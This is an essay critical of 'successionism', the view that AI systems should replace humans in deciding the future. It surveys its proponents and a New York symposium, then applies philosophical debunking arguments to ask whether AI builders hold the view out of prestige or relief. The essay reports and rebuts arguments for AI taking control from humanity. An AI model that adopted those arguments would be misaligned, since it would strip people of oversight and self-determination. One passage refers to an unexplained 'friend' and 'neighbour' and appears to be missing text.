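# Debunking the wish to hand humanity's future to AI successors

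## Who wants AI to inherit the future, and what exactly do they want?

Successionism is the view that it would be good, or at least acceptable, for AI systems to replace humans in deciding how the future goes, and that people should not resist this. This replacement, usually called succession, does not require that humans die out. They might live on, even comfortably, with no say in what happens next. But many successionists also accept human extinction, and a few speak of it cheerfully.

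The idea goes back at least to the 1980s, but its name is recent. *Alignment and Succession*, a 2026 essay hostile to the idea, credits the name to Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at UC Berkeley. Critics have supplied most of the labels and much of the description, and some of the people they describe don't use the name, so it helps to begin with what supporters have said.

### The main holders

Hans Moravec, a roboticist, published *Mind Children* in 1988. The title is Moravec's name for the machines that would come after us.

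In 2015 Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, and Elon Musk quarrelled at Musk's birthday party over whether AI should inherit the future. Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal essay on people who want this, repeats an account from a book by the MIT professor Max Tegmark. In that account, Page argued that "digital life is the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. When Musk disagreed, Page accused him of speciesism, which means giving a being more or less moral weight merely because of its species. Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) adds that Page reportedly dismissed efforts to protect human consciousness as "sentimental nonsense". These accounts are second-hand, and they don't establish how firmly Page held the view or whether he still holds it. Jan Kulveit's *The Memetics of AI Successionism*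 (2025), an essay on why such ideas spread, lists the same accusation, "don't be speciesist", among the arguments that make defending humanity look like bigotry.

Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who posts online as Based Beff Jezos, founded effective accelerationism (e/acc) in 2022. The movement wants advanced AI built as fast as possible and, in Verdon's words, "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner and pioneer of reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards), said in July 2023 that AI "could displace us from existence" and that "we should not resist succession". He has continued to defend that position. Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, campaigns for a "worthy successor", an AI so far beyond us that we would want it to take our place.

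### What they are claiming

These people don't all make the same claim, and one person may make several at once. Sutton is an example. *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, 2026), an essay attacking successionism, collects his remarks.

Sutton has called succession to AI "inevitable", a prediction that someone could accept with despair. Asked about AI causing human extinction, Sutton also said that if humans really were holding the universe back, "I think it would be OK". That is a value judgment, but it applies only if humans are holding the universe back. "We should not resist succession" is a claim about what people ought to do. It is weaker than Verdon's position that we ought to help the process along, at humanity's expense if necessary.

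Wanting AI to take over is different from claiming that it would be good. A person can want it without having worked out why it would be good, or be convinced by an argument that it would be good and still feel no enthusiasm.

None of these claims implies the next. Death is inevitable, but few people think that makes it good. Even someone who is sure that succession would be good might think it would be good only in a thousand years, after much more thought, and so have good reason to resist it this decade. Kulveit thinks successionists defend the modest claim that some form of succession may one day be desirable, then proceed as if they had shown that whatever form is likely to arrive if nobody prevents it will be good. The modest claim is hard to reject outright, but the bolder one needs a separate argument about the AI systems that companies are likely to build.

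Successionists also differ over what they value. AI Frontiers divides them into accelerationists, who want more intelligence, complexity and energy use in the universe, and utilitarians, who want the greatest total wellbeing and don't mind which species has it. Utilitarians reason that if AI systems can be conscious, feel far more pleasure than we can from the same resources, and exist in far larger numbers, then resources would do more good if they went to AI systems than to humans. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, the philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom call such beings "super-beneficiaries". They also describe a compromise in which the super-beneficiaries get 99.99% of resources and humans keep 0.01%.

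The AI Frontiers essay treats utilitarians as the larger danger, partly because so many people at AI companies lean utilitarian, but it concedes that perhaps none of the influential employees it has in mind would endorse human extinction. People can lean towards a theory without accepting the most alarming conclusion a critic can draw from it, so the number of utilitarians at these companies doesn't show how many successionists work there.

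*Alignment and Succession* instead divides successionism into "control" and "experiential" versions. The control version holds that human decisions and judgments should not steer the future. The experiential version holds that a universe with AI minds but no humans or other organic life would have moral worth and might be better than a human one. A person can hold either view without the other. You could want AI systems to govern a world full of contented people, or you could think a universe of happy machines would be worth something and still want humans to decide whether it ever comes about. In its weakest form, the experiential view is only that conscious machines would matter morally, which you can accept without wanting to hand anything over to them. In this report, "succession" refers to control.

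### Merging, delegating and handing over

Some people counted as successionists want to become machines themselves. Transhumanists hope to extend human life, enhance human minds and eventually upload them to computers. Tech Policy Press' *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* distinguishes this plan from the creation of autonomous AIs that have no connection to any particular human and take our place. It is doubtful that uploading could work, and the same article argues that it could not, because selves cannot be duplicated. Still, people who want to be uploaded intend to be part of the future, while succession in the plain sense leaves it to somebody else.

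Delegating to AI is different from making it our successor. A government that uses an AI system to schedule trains has handed over a task but still sets the aim, and it can take the task back. *Alignment and Succession* accepts a good deal of delegation, because AI systems might prove incorruptible in ways officials are not, and that could allow better institutions than any we can build out of people. It objects to the idea that humans shouldn't be the ones choosing and valuing at all.

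Some proposals are hard to classify as either delegation or succession. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) argues for giving most high-stakes decisions to AI systems once they are coherent, well tested and aligned (meaning that they reliably have the aims we intended). This resembles delegation on a large scale, but the systems' values would change as they reflect. If those values can move away from ours when the systems already make the big decisions, it is no longer clear that humans are deciding anything that matters. A fair test is whether people could still change their minds and take the decisions back. If they could not, delegation has become succession, even if people handed over the decisions willingly.

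The opposed wish is for human self-authorship, meaning that humanity decides its own future. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes humanity as having been largely "in the driver's seat" through history, setting and pursuing its own goals, even if people often believed that the goals came from God. *Alignment and Succession* appeals to self-determination: people may have goals simply because they have them, without first proving that no one else's would be better. This wish is compatible with changing human biology, using AI, and even eventually handing over to it. A later humanity might choose to hand over after long reflection, and Kulveit, who thinks successionism both false and dangerous, allows for that. The wish also leaves open how humans should share these decisions. A dictator deciding for everyone would still be a human deciding, but most people who hold this wish presumably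 want something better.

### The symposium in New York

Sigal Samuel's Vox article *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) is the fullest report of successionists talking among themselves. It describes an invitation-only symposium on the "worthy successor" that Faggella held at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. Samuel saw people there from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and from think tanks that help shape the US government's AI policy. The participants know that outsiders find the view repugnant, and they let Samuel in only if the article quoted nobody by name except the keynote speakers.

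Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the audience that AI should be a tool for human flourishing. Faggella called Carson brave and said this was "probably the only room in the country where most people disagree with you". In his own talk, which drew loud applause, Faggella compared consciousness to a flame, perhaps the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, and humanity to the torch that carries it for now. He suggested that if AI could carry the flame further than we can, and produce kinds of bliss and moral value that we can't imagine, we should let it.

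Afterwards a couple of dozen guests went on to a hotel balcony for drinks, where their differences came out. Some were transhumanists who wanted to keep a version of humanity going. A biologist wanted humans to merge with AI, and AI itself to work out how, but this plan ended in succession. After the merger, the biologist said, we should "take it off the leash" and let it direct its own evolution and so ours, though not all humans would make it through. A researcher from one of the major AI companies was "okay with" no humans surviving at all "on the cosmic level", reasoning that the human spirit would live on in AI systems because they have learned from human writing.

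Samuel found that at least one researcher at a leading AI developer holds successionism in its most extreme form, and will say so to a journalist who has promised not to print the name. That is striking, but the evening doesn't quite support Samuel's broader conclusion that successionism "is not a fringe view". The guests had been invited to discuss a successor to humanity, and Carson's presence shows that not everyone who attended agreed with the idea. Nor does one employee speak for a company.

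Samuel's list of powerful sympathisers needs to be read with similar care. Marc Andreessen, the venture capitalist, named e/acc thinkers among his "patron saints". Garry Tan, who runs the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, put "e/acc" in a social media profile and invested in Verdon's company. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote to Verdon, "you cannot outaccelerate me." These are signs of sympathy for a movement that wants rapid technological progress, though Altman's line reads as a joke between rivals. Andreessen insists in his manifesto, in a passage that Kulveit quotes, that we "will always be the masters of technology", which is close to the opposite of succession.

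### How many people hold the view

Nobody has counted the people who want AI to inherit the future, and informed guesses differ a lot. Jaron Lanier, a virtual reality pioneer and critic of Silicon Valley who knows many of the people concerned, told the Wall Street Journal that "the number of people who hold that belief is small" but that they occupy "stations of great influence", as Landymore reports. *Alignment and Succession* agrees that successionists seem few and says that their influence is growing. Tech Policy Press, however, calls the replacement of humanity by autonomous AIs a "wildly popular" idea in Silicon Valley, and cites Lanier telling Vox that many people in AI think it would be good to wipe out humans. Lanier's two remarks may be compatible, since someone who moves in the right circles can meet many members of a small group, but such impressions are weak evidence of the group's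 size.

According to AI Frontiers, Critch estimates that about 5% of AI professionals think AI will be fitter for survival than humans and that we should therefore accept going extinct, as nearly all species do. Critch estimates that about 10% are comfortable with extinction because they think AI will be morally better than us. It is unclear whether the two groups overlap, so the percentages shouldn't be added. Elsewhere Critch has suggested a vaguer figure of more than 1% of AI developers and perhaps as many as 10%. That range is based on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, which is more evidence than most commentators have but far from a random sample. All these figures concern extinction, so they exclude anyone who wants AI in charge of a surviving humanity.

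Any such estimate could be too low, because people who hold these views may be cautious about admitting it. AI Frontiers reports that Michael Druggan voiced accelerationist opinions online while working at xAI and soon afterwards announced that the job had ended because of posts about "my stance on AI philosophy". Colleagues who agree with him have a reason to keep quiet. Estimates could also be too high, because organisers like to think that their movement is growing, and critics who want the public to take a threat seriously have little reason to call it tiny.

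A proper survey would help, and there doesn't seem to be one. The best-known poll of AI researchers, which the group AI Impacts ran in 2023, collected answers from 2,778 people who had published at leading venues. The result that made headlines, as Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* recounts, was a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. But AI Impacts was asking how likely extinction or disempowerment is. A researcher who answers 5% might be horrified by the prospect or perfectly content with it, and the answer looks the same. (The match with Critch's 5% is a coincidence: one number is a probability, the other a share of people.)

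No survey from 2025 or 2026, of researchers or of the public, appears to have asked directly whether it would be good or bad if AI systems took over from humans in deciding the future. The Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* reports that two-thirds of US adults think advanced AI is likely to do "significant harm to humanity" if companies develop it without proper safeguards. Few of them are likely to welcome replacement, but a person can fear a badly made AI and still favour a worthy successor. Faggella's whole campaign depends on that difference.

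### Why the reasons people hold it might matter

Some successionists, however few, help to build the AI systems that would succeed us, and this invites suspicion. They have a motive to call succession good whether or not it is, so their saying so tells us very little. They may still be right, but we would have to examine their arguments to find out. People who campaign against building such systems also have a stake, so their word isn't much better evidence.

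People who build AI and would welcome it taking over may be like the friend. People who want humans to stay in charge are human, so they may be like the neighbour. Either comparison may be unfair, but if both are fair, there may be nothing left to do except go out into the garden.

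## When does the origin of a belief count against it?

People who suspect that AI builders welcome succession because it suits them are making a rough debunking argument, which is an argument that a belief is unjustified because of what caused it. Such arguments are common ("you only think that because you're rich"). Many prove nothing, but some succeed, and philosophers have a fairly good account of what the successful ones have in common.

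The Oxford philosopher Guy Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, sets out the basic form, which has two premises:

- Causal premise: some influence, X, explains why a person believes something.
- Epistemic premise: X is an off-track process.

The conclusion is that the person's belief is unjustified. An off-track process would produce the same belief whether or not that belief was true. If you flip a coin to decide what to believe, the facts don't affect how it lands. Most off-track processes are less random. Kahane gives the example of a doting mother who would think her son's actions admirable whatever he did.

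On some views, someone may be justified in holding a belief that came from a coin flip if they have no idea that it did. Once they learn this, they can't reasonably go on holding the belief as before. Evidence about a belief's origin can undermine it even when that evidence is misleading. Schechter points out in *Etiological Debunking Beyond Belief* that strong but misleading evidence that you were hypnotised should shake you as much as accurate evidence would.

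### Causes and reasons

The standard objection to debunking arguments is that they commit the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a claim by its origin instead of the reasons for it. *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy* (2021), on the Blog of the APA, gives an example. Nazi Germany was the first country to ban smoking in public, and German scientists were among the first to show that smoking causes cancer. When Western countries later considered similar bans, the tobacco industry publicized this history. But who discovered the link has no bearing on whether smoking causes cancer.

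Kahane's example is Karl Marx, who argued that workers under capitalism become alienated from their work and from themselves. Marx seems to have suffered from hidradenitis suppurativa, an agonising skin disease that is said to cause self-loathing, and someone has suggested that the theory of alienation came from the disease. Even if that is right, Marx gave reasons for the theory, and anyone who wants to reject it has to find something wrong with those reasons.

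People can also commit the fallacy in a belief's favor. In Klement (2002), *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, a politician adopts a position on gun control because a study shows that her constituents won't elect her otherwise. Her motive doesn't make the position wrong. If the position had instead cost her donations, we might admire her courage, but that wouldn't make the position right. The same goes for successionists and their critics, some of whom suffer for what they say.

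The origin of a belief matters when we rely on it as a reason to hold the belief. If I think the cat is on the mat because I looked from a few feet away in daylight, I have an excellent reason for my belief, since looking at nearby things in good light is reliable. If I then learn that I was looking at an arrangement of mirrors, I lose that reason. A good debunking argument likewise takes away support that the believer thought the belief had.

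### Leaving room for good reasons

Every belief has some causes that have nothing to do with its truth. Kahane imagines that if Einstein had been more musically talented, he might never have taken up physics or come to believe the theory of relativity. Schechter describes feeling hungry, opening the fridge and noticing that the bulb had burned out. Neither case gives a reason to doubt the belief. Hunger led Schechter to open the fridge, but the belief that the bulb had burned out came from seeing that it was dark.

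So an off-track process counts against a belief only if it explains the belief so fully that it rules out any role for a process that tracks the truth. Marx's illness might only have drawn his attention to something he had independent reason to believe, and then it would be as harmless as Einstein's lack of musical talent.

The off-track influence might also have given him the belief at first and then stopped sustaining it. Someone who gets an idea for a bad reason can look for good reasons, find them, and from then on hold the idea because of them. Kahane calls this post hoc justification and distinguishes it from post hoc rationalisation, where the off-track influence also shapes which reasons the person finds convincing. The two are hard to tell apart from outside because the person can list arguments in both cases. To distinguish them, we would want to know whether the person would have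 dropped the belief if the arguments had failed.

Suppose an AI researcher first came to favor handing the future to AI successors because the idea made the work feel important. If the researcher then went through the arguments carefully, and would have given up the idea had they turned out badly, its origin no longer counts against the belief. To debunk it, a critic has to show that the researcher still holds it because of that feeling, which is harder than showing that it began that way.

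Even then, the arguments may be good, and a critic who proves that every living successionist is rationalising has not answered them. A prejudiced juror might vote to convict when the evidence happens to be overwhelming. The juror's belief in the defendant's guilt is unjustified, but someone else could read the same evidence and be fully justified in believing it. Kahane therefore distinguishes whether a belief is justified from whether it could be justified.

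Kahane also complains that writers who use this method tend to propose a surprising hypothesis about where a view came from, then treat the hypothesis as established, and then treat the view as discredited. The causal premise is an ambitious claim about what goes on in people's heads, and it needs evidence. That evidence may be enough if it makes an off-track origin much more plausible than a truth-tracking one, even if it leaves some details unsettled.

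### Where reasons run out

Arguments about value eventually reach a point where nobody can give a further reason. Most of us think pain is bad in itself, for example, but it is hard to justify that belief except by saying that it seems true when we think about it. Philosophers call such a judgment an intuition.

Exposing a believer's motives doesn't refute an argument for the belief, and other people can still use that argument. But if the belief rests only on an intuition, discrediting the intuition may leave the belief with no support. The believer could look for other support, but Kahane says there is not much point, because the intuition was the only reason to suspect that the belief was true. A moral theory may not help either, because if people accepted it for fitting the intuition, it loses support too.

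Parts of the case for succession don't depend on intuition in this way. It is hard to know whether AI systems can be conscious, or could get more wellbeing from the same resources than we do, but there is evidence and argument to consider. Other parts do seem to come down to intuition. Faggella's picture of consciousness as a flame and humanity as its torch appeals to people who already feel that the flame is what counts. It doesn't prove them right over people who feel that it matters who carries the flame or who decides where it goes. On questions like these, it matters a lot why people feel as they do.

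### Debunking a wish

Many people's attitude toward AI succession is more a wish than a belief. A wish isn't true or false, so it isn't obvious how anyone could debunk it.

The philosopher Derek Parfit, whom Kahane quotes, faced this problem with our attitudes to time. Most people would rather have had a great deal of pain yesterday than a little pain tomorrow. Parfit thought this attitude was irrational and that evolution could easily explain it, but he said the explanation was neutral on whether it was justified. The explanation only undercut the argument that the attitude must be justified because everyone has it. We would all have it whether or not it was justified, so our agreement is not evidence that it is.

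Agreement can lose its value as evidence even when no individual has reasoned badly. Hedonists hold that only pleasure is good for us. Philosophers widely agree that the "experience machine", an imaginary device that would give you any experiences you liked, refutes them, since few of us would want to plug in for life. According to Kahane, the philosopher Tim Mulgan noticed that many undergraduates are unmoved by the example and that few of these go on to become philosophers. Agreement among a group of successionists might result from similar self-selection.

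But Kahane thinks that Parfit conceded too much. People who have an attitude usually believe that it is justified, and that belief can be debunked like any other. A debunking explanation shows that we have no good reason to think the attitude justified unless we can find support for it elsewhere, though it does not show that the attitude is unjustified. So to debunk the wish for AI to inherit the future, a critic should target the belief that the wish is warranted, that is, that succession would be good.

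Schechter argues that desires, hopes and fears can be debunked directly, not only by debunking a belief behind them. If I learn that a hypnotist at a party gave me my sudden desire to dance like a chicken, it becomes less rational for me to keep wanting to. The same might be true of my preference for one brand of shaving cream if I learn that it came from clever marketing. But a headache is neither rational nor irrational, so learning its cause can't debunk it.

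The two routes usually reach the same conclusion, since most prominent successionists say that succession would be good, or at least acceptable. But Kahane's argument doesn't apply to someone who simply wants succession without claiming that it would be good or acceptable. Schechter's might, depending on whether a wish can fit its object well or badly, as fear fits a tiger better than a harmless lizard. That idea is more controversial than the claim that beliefs can be unjustified, so the indirect route is safer.

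### The debunker's dilemma

The philosophers Victor Kumar and Joshua May, in *How to Debunk Moral Beliefs* (2019), think that many ambitious debunking arguments fail for the same reason. A debunker needs to find a disreputable influence that is the main basis of the belief and doesn't merely contribute to it. In practice, this is hard, because the disreputable influences on our moral beliefs tend to be minor.

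Some philosophers have argued that disgust distorts moral judgment. Psychologists have tested this by exposing people to something disgusting and then asking them how wrong an unrelated action is. Disgust from an unrelated source is plainly a bad guide, but Kumar and May report that it makes people's judgments slightly harsher at most, without turning approval into condemnation, and in a meta-analysis the effect vanished after correction for publication bias. The order or wording of a moral dilemma shouldn't affect our answer either. Sometimes it does, but in studies that found an effect, about 80% of the intuitions stayed the same.

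Evolution has the opposite problem. It has surely had a large influence on what we think is right, but partly by making us care about fairness, reciprocity and the suffering of others, which are not silly things to base a moral belief on. If the debunker says we hold our beliefs merely because they helped our ancestors to breed, that would be a terrible basis, but the causal premise is false. If the debunker describes the causes accurately, they no longer look so bad.

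Kumar and May make this point about arguments against all of morality, or a large part of it. They think narrower debunking can succeed, especially when it compares two similar cases. Their example is a well-known study in which judges granted parole to roughly 65% of applicants just after a meal and to almost none just before one. If hunger explains the difference, the judges aren't entitled to treat the two groups differently. (Kumar and May add that one study would not be enough to establish this.) But we can't tell from the finding whether hungry judges are too harsh or well-fed ones too lenient.

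Successionism is a fairly specific view, but its supporters come to it in different ways, some through utilitarianism and others through enthusiasm for technology. No single influence need be the main basis for all of them, which makes narrow debunking harder. Comparing cases would be more informative. If a researcher would happily see her own company's AI succeed humanity but is horrified at the idea of a rival's doing so, and can't point to any relevant difference between them, then something other than the successor's merits is influencing her. She would still have to decide which of the two reactions to keep.

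### Beliefs that are suspiciously convenient

We rarely have an experiment that isolates what sustains a particular person's belief. More often we can see only that the belief suits them. In *Suspiciously Convenient Beliefs and the Pathologies of (Epistemological) Ideal Theory*, Alex Worsnip asks how much this should count against the belief, and begins with a sincere billionaire who has become convinced that income tax is theft and has sophisticated arguments for it.

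A billionaire's belief that taxation is theft could be convenient in two ways. If it were true, the billionaire wouldn't have to choose between being just and being rich. This can lead to wishful thinking, in which we believe something because we would like it to be so. The belief is also comfortable to hold whether or not it is true, because it lets the billionaire think that justice is on their side. This can lead to motivated reasoning, in which what we want to believe steers our reasoning, usually without our noticing.

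Motivated reasoners look for evidence where they expect to like what they find, give too much weight to whatever supports the belief they want, and explain the rest away. To them, this feels like following the argument where it leads, so the billionaire may be sincere and still be a motivated reasoner. The quality of his arguments doesn't clear him of suspicion either, because clever people can build plausible arguments for almost anything.

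Worsnip draws a modest conclusion from this. If a belief is convenient, that is some evidence that motivated reasoning produced it, and evidence of motivated reasoning is some evidence that the belief is irrational. Evidence that one of your beliefs is irrational should make you less confident in it. So when you notice that a belief is suspiciously convenient, you should become less confident in it, though you needn't give it up. The case is stronger when there is a pattern of convenient beliefs. A judge who claims to follow only the plain meaning of the law might find once or twice that it agrees with her politics, but coincidence is a poor explanation if it always does.

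Some philosophers reply that only the arguments and evidence should count. In Eyal Tal's version, you can ignore signs of bias whether or not your belief is well supported. If it is, the signs are misleading. If it isn't, you should already have given it up, and the signs add nothing new.

As Worsnip says, this would be good advice for a perfect reasoner. The rest of us can't reliably tell which of the two situations we are in, and motivated reasoning makes this harder by making bad arguments look good. People who try to follow the rule "keep the belief if the arguments really support it" will end up keeping nearly everything. The reply is convincing for questions like succession, where much depends on how we weigh values that nobody can measure. It matters less where other people can check the work. A mathematician who would win a prize for proving a theorem has a strong motive to think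 the proof is correct, but others can settle whether it is by reading it.

Most people hold some beliefs that suit them, and some of these are true and well supported. A belief's convenience shows that the person had a motive to hold it, but not how much that motive contributed. Convenience alone therefore falls well short of showing that the motive was the main basis for the belief.

### When to worry about your own beliefs

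In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen chose to study at Oxford over Harvard. Cohen later noticed that people of the same generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept the distinction between statements that are true by their meaning alone and statements whose truth depends on how the world is, while those who had studied at Harvard tended to reject it. Both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen accepted the distinction, apparently because of studying at Oxford, and found this disturbing.

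Katia Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, uses the case to ask when such discoveries should change our minds. They can't always do so, because irrelevant factors have influenced everything we believe. Vavova argues that you should revise a belief to the extent that you have good independent reason to think you are mistaken about it. A reason is independent if it doesn't rely on the belief in question or on the arguments and evidence that led you to it.

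To see why independence matters, suppose you take part in an experiment in which you watch a short video, read some data on whether pets help chronically ill elderly people, and become convinced that they do. The experimenters then tell you that for half the participants the video contained hidden cues that pushed them towards this conclusion, and that they can't tell you which half you were in. You now have a 50% chance of having been primed. It would be absurd to reply, "Pets do help, and that's what I believe, so luckily I wasn't one of those people," because you can't use the suspect belief to show that you weren't primed.

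The experimenters could conceivably have been primed by someone else too, but they have no reason to think so, so they need not revise their beliefs. Vavova holds that we should revise a belief when we have some reason to think error probable, not when error is merely possible. A stricter rule would require us to lower our confidence in any belief unless we had independent proof that we were reliable. Nobody could meet that standard for all their beliefs at once, so it would lead to doubt about everything.

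Cohen has reason to worry, because he thought Oxford and Harvard trained philosophers equally well, and at least one of them was evidently leading its students to a false view. If he had known that the Harvard professors were charismatic and the Oxford ones dull, he could have worried less, because he would have had a reason, independent of the distinction itself, to suspect that charisma had swayed the Harvard students.

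Schechter doubts that anyone can write a rule that picks out just the harmful influences, and Vavova doesn't really offer one. Under the condition, we look for evidence of error, but we have to work out case by case what counts as such evidence. It is still useful because it constrains both sides. Successionists cannot defend themselves by saying that succession is good and that their careers luckily led them to see it. Their critics need some reason to think that people in that position tend to get this kind of question wrong, not just the possibility of bias. Someone who builds AI systems has a stake in them but also knows a lot about them, so their position may help with some questions and hurt with others.

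### How far confidence should fall

So far we have treated a belief as either justified or not. It is more realistic to ask how confident someone should be, as Shang Long Yeo does in *A Bayesian Analysis of Debunking Arguments in Ethics*. Yeo uses probabilities to update beliefs on evidence (Bayesian reasoning), and treats an intuition as the same kind of evidence as a medical test result.

Suppose a doctor thinks there is a 20% chance that a patient has some disease. The test comes up positive for 90% of people who have it and for 30% of people who don't. A positive result should raise the doctor's estimate to 43%. If the doctor then learns that the test kit is faulty and comes up positive as often for healthy people as for sick people, the estimate should go back to 20% rather than to zero.

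Debunkers can attack an intuition in two ways, and Yeo shows that one is more powerful. Suppose you are 50% confident in some moral claim, and you would have an intuition in its favour 90% of the time if it were true and 10% of the time if it were false. Having the intuition raises your confidence to 90%. If a debunker shows that you could easily have lacked the intuition even if the claim were true, so that your chance of having it in that case was 50% rather than 90%, your confidence falls only to 83%. If the debunker instead shows that you could easily have had the intuition even if the claim were false, so that your chance of having it in that case was 50% rather than 10%, your confidence falls to 64%. The second attack is stronger in general, as long as you took the intuition to favour the claim at all. A successionist should therefore be much more troubled to learn that they would have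 welcomed succession even if it were terrible than to learn that they would have thought otherwise in another career.

Here is an invented example, simpler than Yeo's own model. Let H be the claim that a well-made AI successor would be a better heir than humanity. A thinker starts by giving H a probability of 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. She then notices a strong conviction that H is true. She takes this as evidence because she thinks she would have the conviction with probability 0.8 if H were true and only 0.2 if H were false. The conviction is four times as likely if H is true, so it multiplies the odds by four. The odds are now 1 to 1, which gives H a probability of 50%.

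Now she learns that an off-track process, such as pride in her work, may have produced the conviction. Call the probability of this q. If the process was at work, she would have had the conviction whether or not H was true. If it wasn't, the old figures of 0.8 and 0.2 still apply. The conviction is now likelier under H by a factor of

(q + 0.8(1 − q)) / (q + 0.2(1 − q))

and the results are as follows.

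| q | Chance of the conviction if H is true | Chance if H is false | Ratio | Probability of H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 4.00 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.50 | 27% |
| 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 1.07 | 21% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 20% |

A critic can greatly weaken the conviction's support for H without proving the causal premise beyond doubt. Even a 50% chance that pride produced the conviction removes 23 of the 30 points that the conviction had added, because it triples the chance that she would feel this way if H were false.

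But the probability of H never drops below 20%, however sure the critic becomes. Debunking removes the support that the conviction gave H, but does not prove H false. To push the probability lower, the critic would need to show that the conviction came from a process that makes people more likely to believe H when it is false than when it is true. Klement calls such processes anti-reliable and thinks they are rare. Even a magic eight-ball, a toy that answers yes-or-no questions at random, is right half the time. Pride might make people welcome any successor they had built, but it would be strange if it made them keener on bad successors than good ones.

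The drop also depends on how the thinker got to 50%. Yeo stresses that debunking an intuition affects only people who had treated it as evidence and given it too much weight. Someone who had already allowed for the influence of pride should not subtract it again. Critics can double-count too. If evolution gave us parental feelings, and those feelings make AI builders fond of their systems, these are two stages of one explanation. Once we know how unreliable the feelings are as a guide, learning where they came from gives us no further reason to discount them.

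Finally, not everyone would start at 20%. Someone who started at 60% would have risen to 86% because of the same conviction, and complete debunking would bring them back to 60%. They would still think a well-made AI would probably be the better heir. To change their mind, a critic would have to argue about what makes a good heir.

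## Do AI builders favour succession because it flatters and excuses their work?

Someone who builds AI might like the idea of succession for two reasons. If AI is going to inherit the future, building it is about the most important thing anyone has ever done, and the builders will get the credit. The idea could also comfort builders who think their work is dangerous, because they have less to feel guilty about if it is good for AI to take over.

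Flattery and comfort are separate explanations for why AI builders favour succession, though critics of successionism often treat them as one. They fit different people, because only builders who worry about AI need comfort, while any builder can enjoy feeling important.

### Prestige

Moravec, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and others have predicted that people will copy their minds into machines, which will spread through the cosmos and live forever. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, traces this vision to Jewish and Christian beliefs about the end of the world, in which God will soon defeat evil and give the faithful new bodies in a perfect kingdom. In the newer version, technology will soon free us from our bodies and we will live on as software. Geraci argues that such visions matter to science because they bring in public and private money for robotics and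 AI.

Geraci gives examples in an article of the same year, *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*. Congress invited Kurzweil to speak in favour of a nanotechnology bill, and Geraci says advocacy by Kurzweil and others led Congress to double its spending on the field. A programme director at the National Science Foundation, a major funder of American research, helped found a group that wants to make mind uploading possible. Kurzweil's Singularity University opened on a NASA campus with money from Google, and more than 1,200 people applied for the 40 places on its first graduate programme. Geraci thinks themes of salvation give these ideas "cultural authority", even though most of the writers who use them don't believe in God.

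All this is evidence that a grand story about the future can attract money and attention, but people might believe the story for other reasons, with the money as a side effect. Some of the money also went to nanotechnology, and Kurzweil's story is about humans joining the machines, not leaving the future to them.

Geraci's findings about roboticists complicate the argument further. Geraci says robotics research does not depend on these promises. At Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute, where Moravec used to work, many people said they had never discussed them. In a survey that Geraci promoted through a robotics website, 30% of enthusiasts had read at least one book of this kind, but people can read Moravec without wanting what he wants. In Japan, Shinto priests performed rituals when some factories brought in their first robots, and robots gained a respected place in public life,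 seemingly without anyone having to present them as humanity's heirs.

Prestige could still have an effect through selection. If funders and journalists favour researchers with cosmic ambitions, those researchers will rise and hire people who think like them, even if nobody adopts a belief to get ahead. Geraci's evidence is compatible with this, but it doesn't include enough detail about individual careers to show it.

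The journalist Jasmine Sun writes in *are you high-agency or an NPC?* (2025), an essay on Silicon Valley slang, that the lowest-status thing a person can be there is a "decel" or "doomer", someone who wants to slow AI down or expects it to end badly. In June 2026 she told Zershaaneh Qureshi of the careers-advice group 80,000 Hours that "vice signalling" was on the rise, with young founders trying to look edgy by advertising how little they care about the consequences. Her examples were the start-ups Mechanize, which promises to replace all human labour, and Cluely, whose slogan is "Cheat on everything."

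People can earn this kind of status by building fast and sneering at doomers, as Marc Andreessen does, without wanting AI to rule anybody. Sun adds that contempt for doomers is more typical of venture capitalists and start-ups than of the leading AI companies, which employ many people who share their fears. Technical safety work is well respected at these companies, partly because pioneers such as Geoffrey Hinton have warned about AI's dangers. So the people who build the most powerful systems don't obviously gain status among their colleagues by welcoming succession.

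The people who expressed such views to Sun did so on condition of anonymity. One said he worried that "the monkeys", meaning humans, might still be running the show in the future. If he held this view because it brought him public admiration, we would expect him to express it publicly. He might still enjoy the admiration of a small circle, or the thought of how much his work matters.

### Relief

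Jan Kulveit's *The Memetics of AI Successionism* is mainly about comfort. The argument starts from five tensions that anyone close to AI development is likely to feel:

- Most people who make AI more capable know the arguments that it could escape human control, yet they carry on, and they want to think of themselves as good people.
- Even if nothing goes badly wrong, AI that surpasses us would make many human abilities and achievements matter less, which is a sad thought.
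- The possibility of a catastrophe that destroys everything of value is so dreadful that people have a motive to play it down or see it in some other light.
- People want to be on the winning side of history, and resisting AI may look like joining the losers.
- For centuries technology has mostly made life better, so it is jarring to hear that this technology might end it.

The discomfort of holding beliefs that clash in this way is called cognitive dissonance. Kulveit explains it with a theory that the brain constantly tries to reduce errors in its predictions. It does this partly by improving its picture of the world, but it also tries to reduce conflict between its existing beliefs. An idea that removes such a conflict can therefore be attractive whether or not it is true.

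When many people feel the same discomfort, any idea that relieves it has a ready audience. Nobody has to design such an idea, because people keep recombining ideas they already know and repeating the versions that catch on. Kulveit compares this to a search that will eventually turn up something suitable. For AI builders, a suitable idea would let them believe that they are heroes on the right side of history and that the future will be good. Successionism does this, and it draws on ideas that were already familiar, including guilt about how humans treat animals and the civil-rights movement's lesson that we should widen our moral concern.

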